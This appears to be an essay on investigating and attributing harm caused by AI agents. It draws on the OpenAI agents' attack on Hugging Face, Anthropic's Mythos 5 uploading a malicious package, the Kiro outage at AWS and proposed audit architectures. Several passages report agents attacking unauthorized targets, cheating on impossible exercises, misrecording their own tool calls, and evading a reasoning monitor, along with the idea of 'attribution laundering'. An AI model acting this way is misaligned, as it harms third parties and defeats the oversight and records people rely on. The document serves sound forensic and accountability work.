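Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes from the timeline Hugging Face later published, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had recovered some of the agent's logs from a hijacked outside server. Its investigators matched the logged actions to shell commands and to the company's own platform logs. AgentSight and ExecWeave try to match records in a similar way on one machine, but here the two records came from different organizations. The total includes only actions Hugging Face could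 recover, so it doesn't show how many are missing.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes an estimate of how much was missing from the investigators' records. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of what the agents did there.

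The same method would work on Dana's laptop. An investigator could pick files that the agent is known to have written and look for the matching events in the system log to estimate how many events the collector lost.

Wijk and colleagues also lacked a time for each action, because the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. They reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 tool calls with exact times. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately misrecorded, though only in small and obvious experiments.

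The two companies' records also differ on the number of agents. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 that took part. A victim can often tell that software acted, but may not be able to tell one agent from several hundred that share the same tools and passwords.

### Looking for the instruction

The agents' task was a security exercise, with instructions to use one particular weakness in a test program. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat.

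Some agents received requests from other agents to take part in wider projects. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. They note that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. An investigator who looked only for the nearest request would conclude that the coordinating agent gave the instructions, although no person had given it authority over the others. Following the requests back until they reach a person or run out gives a more useful answer. Here they lead to the people who set the exercise, whose request did not cover the attack.

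Anthropic's prompts are harder to classify because they did include a request for an attack, but none specified which systems Claude could target. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, this would probably count as an action derived from an ambiguous instruction.

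The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In July, Anthropic had written that Claude believed the real systems were simulated, because its reasoning repeatedly described them that way. In September, Anthropic withdrew this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. By then it had used several methods:

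| Method | Result for Mythos 5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning in the transcript | It clearly treated new evidence as real in 1% of actions | Models don't state everything that affects them |
| Showing the same tool results, out of context, to other copies of the model | They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems | The copies lacked the context of the task |
| Pausing the transcript to ask about real harm | It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when told the answer was private | Answers depend on the wording |
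| Rerunning the model from an edited transcript | Stronger hints that the system was real hardly changed its actions | Edits can't fully recreate the original conditions |

The reruns are the most useful for attribution because they can test whether a missing instruction mattered. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing in the context, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A better prompt might therefore have prevented the incident, but these figures don't prove it. The original run contained about 1,900 actions, so a limit stated at the start would soon have been far more than three turns back.

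### Language models as log readers

No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, and even 1,300 long ones were too many for Wijk and colleagues. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Anthropic had a similar problem in a test of a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

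*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) examines a less obvious error, using saved sessions of agents working for a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent listed the inputs it was relying on, under labels such as "in-3". To find out where an account number came from, an investigator needs a table that links each label to a record.

Let *H* be the earlier outside records that contain the account number, *B* the labels the agent cited, and *m*(*b*) the record that label *b* stands for. The records that contain the number and that the agent cited are

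*H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}.

Without the table *m*, an investigator usually can't work this out and should answer that the evidence is insufficient.

Yun and colleagues gave 64 cases to two language models. Without the table, the model Sonnet still found every record containing the value in question. But in the 28 cases that required the table, it named a cited source 26 times, although nothing it had been shown established the link. Of these 26 answers, 22 matched the full records, which Sonnet had not seen.

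Sonnet would therefore have scored 79% on the 28 cases in a test that counted only correct answers. The four wrong answers are the problem for an investigator, because the evidence doesn't distinguish them from the 22 answers that were correct by luck. Adding the table improved both models' results, but renaming the labels alone did not reliably help.

The study covers one narrow type of question, but its lesson applies to Dana's case. Suppose the agent refers to "the README" in its reasoning and her project has two. A language model would probably pick the README that contains /srv, and would probably be right. But the report should describe the source as unconfirmed unless the transcript records which file the agent opened.

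### How strongly to state a finding

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a system that would limit in advance what investigators may claim. The design assumes that the agents under investigation may try to mislead the investigator. Recorders outside the agents' control would therefore log every model request, tool call, message between agents, memory write and task delegation. Each recorder would number and sign its entries so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

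Every finding then gets one of four grades:

| Grade | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the record | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A protected log from one recorder, with proof that no entry is altered or missing | What the log recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus replays in which removing the suspected cause changes the outcome | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent recorders in separate organizations | Which person or organization was behind it |

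The highest grade available depends on what somebody set up beforehand. Without protected recording, every finding stays at E0, however careful the investigation.

That rule seems too strict, because it would make every finding about Dana's laptop a hypothesis. The log entry for rm is good evidence that rm deleted the archive, unless someone had both a reason and the means to forge it. Requiring independent recorders is easier to defend. Suppose two logs each have a 1% chance of being wrong about who wrote clean.sh. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. But if both logs are on the same laptop, and there is a 0.5% chance that someone with administrator rights changed both, the chance that both are wrong is about 50 times as high.

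The design also includes a measure for harm that many agents cause together. Let *A* be the set of all agents, and let *v*(*S*) be how much the probability of harm falls when investigators replay events without the agents in *S*. The measure is

ρ = [*v*(*A*) − Σ *v*({*a*})] / *v*(*A*),

where the sum is over the individual agents. Suppose three agents had each written a script that would have deleted the archive. Removing one agent would change nothing, and removing all three would save the archive, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If one agent had written the script and another had run it, removing either would save the archive, and ρ = (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

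When the value is near 1, investigators should not clear an agent just because the harm would have happened without it. Sardianos and colleagues worry that agents could deliberately spread an act among themselves so that each is cleared this way, which they call attribution laundering. The attack on Hugging Face was similarly spread out, whether or not anyone intended it, and removing any one of 700 agents would probably have made little difference.

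Sardianos and colleagues call their proposal "an architecture, not a system", and nobody has tested it in a deployment. They don't know whether the recording would be affordable. They also recommend withholding E2 when investigators can't replay a hosted model because the provider has changed it, so many findings about agents like Dana's could never go beyond E1.

They criticize operating-system provenance because text can influence an agent without leaving a trace in the kernel's records. That is true of the README, but their design has the opposite gap. It would record the tool call that wrote clean.sh but miss the deletion, because make and rm ran without an agent.

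For Dana's archive, it may be clearer to replace a single grade with a short statement of what supports each finding:

| Finding | Evidence | How to state it |
|---|---|---|
| rm deleted the archive | System log | Established, provided that the log is genuine |
| The agent wrote clean.sh | System log and a matching tool call | Established, though both records were on the same laptop |
| A person at the laptop started the release | Process lineage and 13 physical key presses | Very likely; identifying Dana needs further evidence |
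| The README led to the faulty pattern | Reruns with and without the line about /srv | Probable, if the model has not changed |
| Dana asked for the deletion | No such message in the transcript | Unsupported by the surviving records |

"Dana did not ask for the deletion" would be a stronger claim than the one in the last row, and it would require proof that the transcript is complete and that she gave no instructions elsewhere.

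### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires such records, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions or policing. Four of its articles, as adopted in 2024, matter most here:

| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems | The ability to log events automatically |
| 19 | Providers of these systems | Keeping the logs they control for at least six months |
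| 26 | Organizations that use the systems | Keeping the logs they control for at least six months |
| 73 | Providers | Reporting serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner for the gravest |

The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation that changed the dates took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Data Protection Report (2026), duties for providers and users of high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products.

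None of the four articles contains a general requirement to record whether a person or an AI system took each action. The closest rule, in Article 12, applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, and requires their logs to show which people checked the results. A coding agent used for ordinary software work would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, so Dana's employer could keep no logs of the agent and still comply with them.

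Article 73 also requires a provider to judge whether its system caused a serious incident, because it must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. That judgment will be hard to make within 15 days if the provider can't tell the system's actions from the user's in the logs.

Technical standards are at an earlier stage. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose separate but linked records from each party, which would make the parties easier to tell apart. Their proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and nobody is required to follow it. Sardianos and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in audit function, and that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person who granted it.

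### Who holds the records

The evidence about Dana's archive would be split between at least three parties.

| Holder | Main records | What the others can't easily find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Transcript, project files, shell history | What she asked the agent to do |
| Her employer | Server copy of the audit log, account permissions | Who allowed her account to delete files in /srv |
| The model provider | Requests, replies and model version | The exact context in turn 9, if the provider kept it |

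Each party also has an interest in the outcome. If the employer uses its server log to accuse Dana, she needs to see that log to respond. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace an agent's important actions to a person, limit them to what that person delegated, and contest them afterward. Few of the documented deployments it reviewed reliably met all three conditions.

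Access to a provider's records usually depends on the provider's cooperation. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but decided which non-public details they could publish. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when making judgments about the report's drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved, which they would need to do for reruns, and to analyze the models' training data.

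Keeping records longer would help investigators and harm privacy. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, because intruders can go undetected for a long time and lawsuits take longer still. But a transcript may contain passwords, private messages and a company's source code. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came from internal testing and training. Searching customers' conversations in a similar way would be far more intrusive.

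Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes of the records for years and deleting the contents sooner. If Dana had kept her own copy of a transcript, the provider's hash could show that nobody had altered it. If everyone had deleted the transcript, nobody could recover it from the hash.

Investigators also need to protect any copies they make of the records. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in its logs. It switched to a model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in those logs from leaving the company.

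### Attribution and responsibility

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagreed publicly in February 2026 about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. In that account, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

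Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work, and that only one service in one region was affected. According to The Decoder, the company called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon first denied that this one had affected AWS and later said it had occurred elsewhere in the company.

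Neither side has published logs. If the newspaper's account is right, Kiro's loop was the initiating actor of the deletion, and the engineer was the instructing party, who had asked for some change but perhaps not this one. A good record could confirm both points. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that Kiro asks for permission by default, so the record could also show whether the engineer approved the deletion.

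The record would still not determine whether to call the outage an AI error or a user error, because the outage needed both the agent's decision and the permission to carry it out. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but that doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment. The *Financial Times* article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible whether the error was the AI's or the user's.

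Responsibility also depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it, so Sardianos and colleagues report cause, responsibility and accountability separately. In Anthropic's tests, its models carried out the intrusions, and an outside partner had built the environments. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

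Legal responsibility can stay unsettled even when it is clear who acted. OpenAI itself said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet.

In the case of Dana's archive, the records could show that the agent wrote a faulty script and that she ran it without having asked for the deletion. Her employer would then have to consider whether she should have read the script, whether the agent's maker should have designed it to warn her about the pattern, and why an ordinary build could delete the customer data. The employer's permission settings, which were in place before Dana started the agent, may be the most important evidence on that last question.
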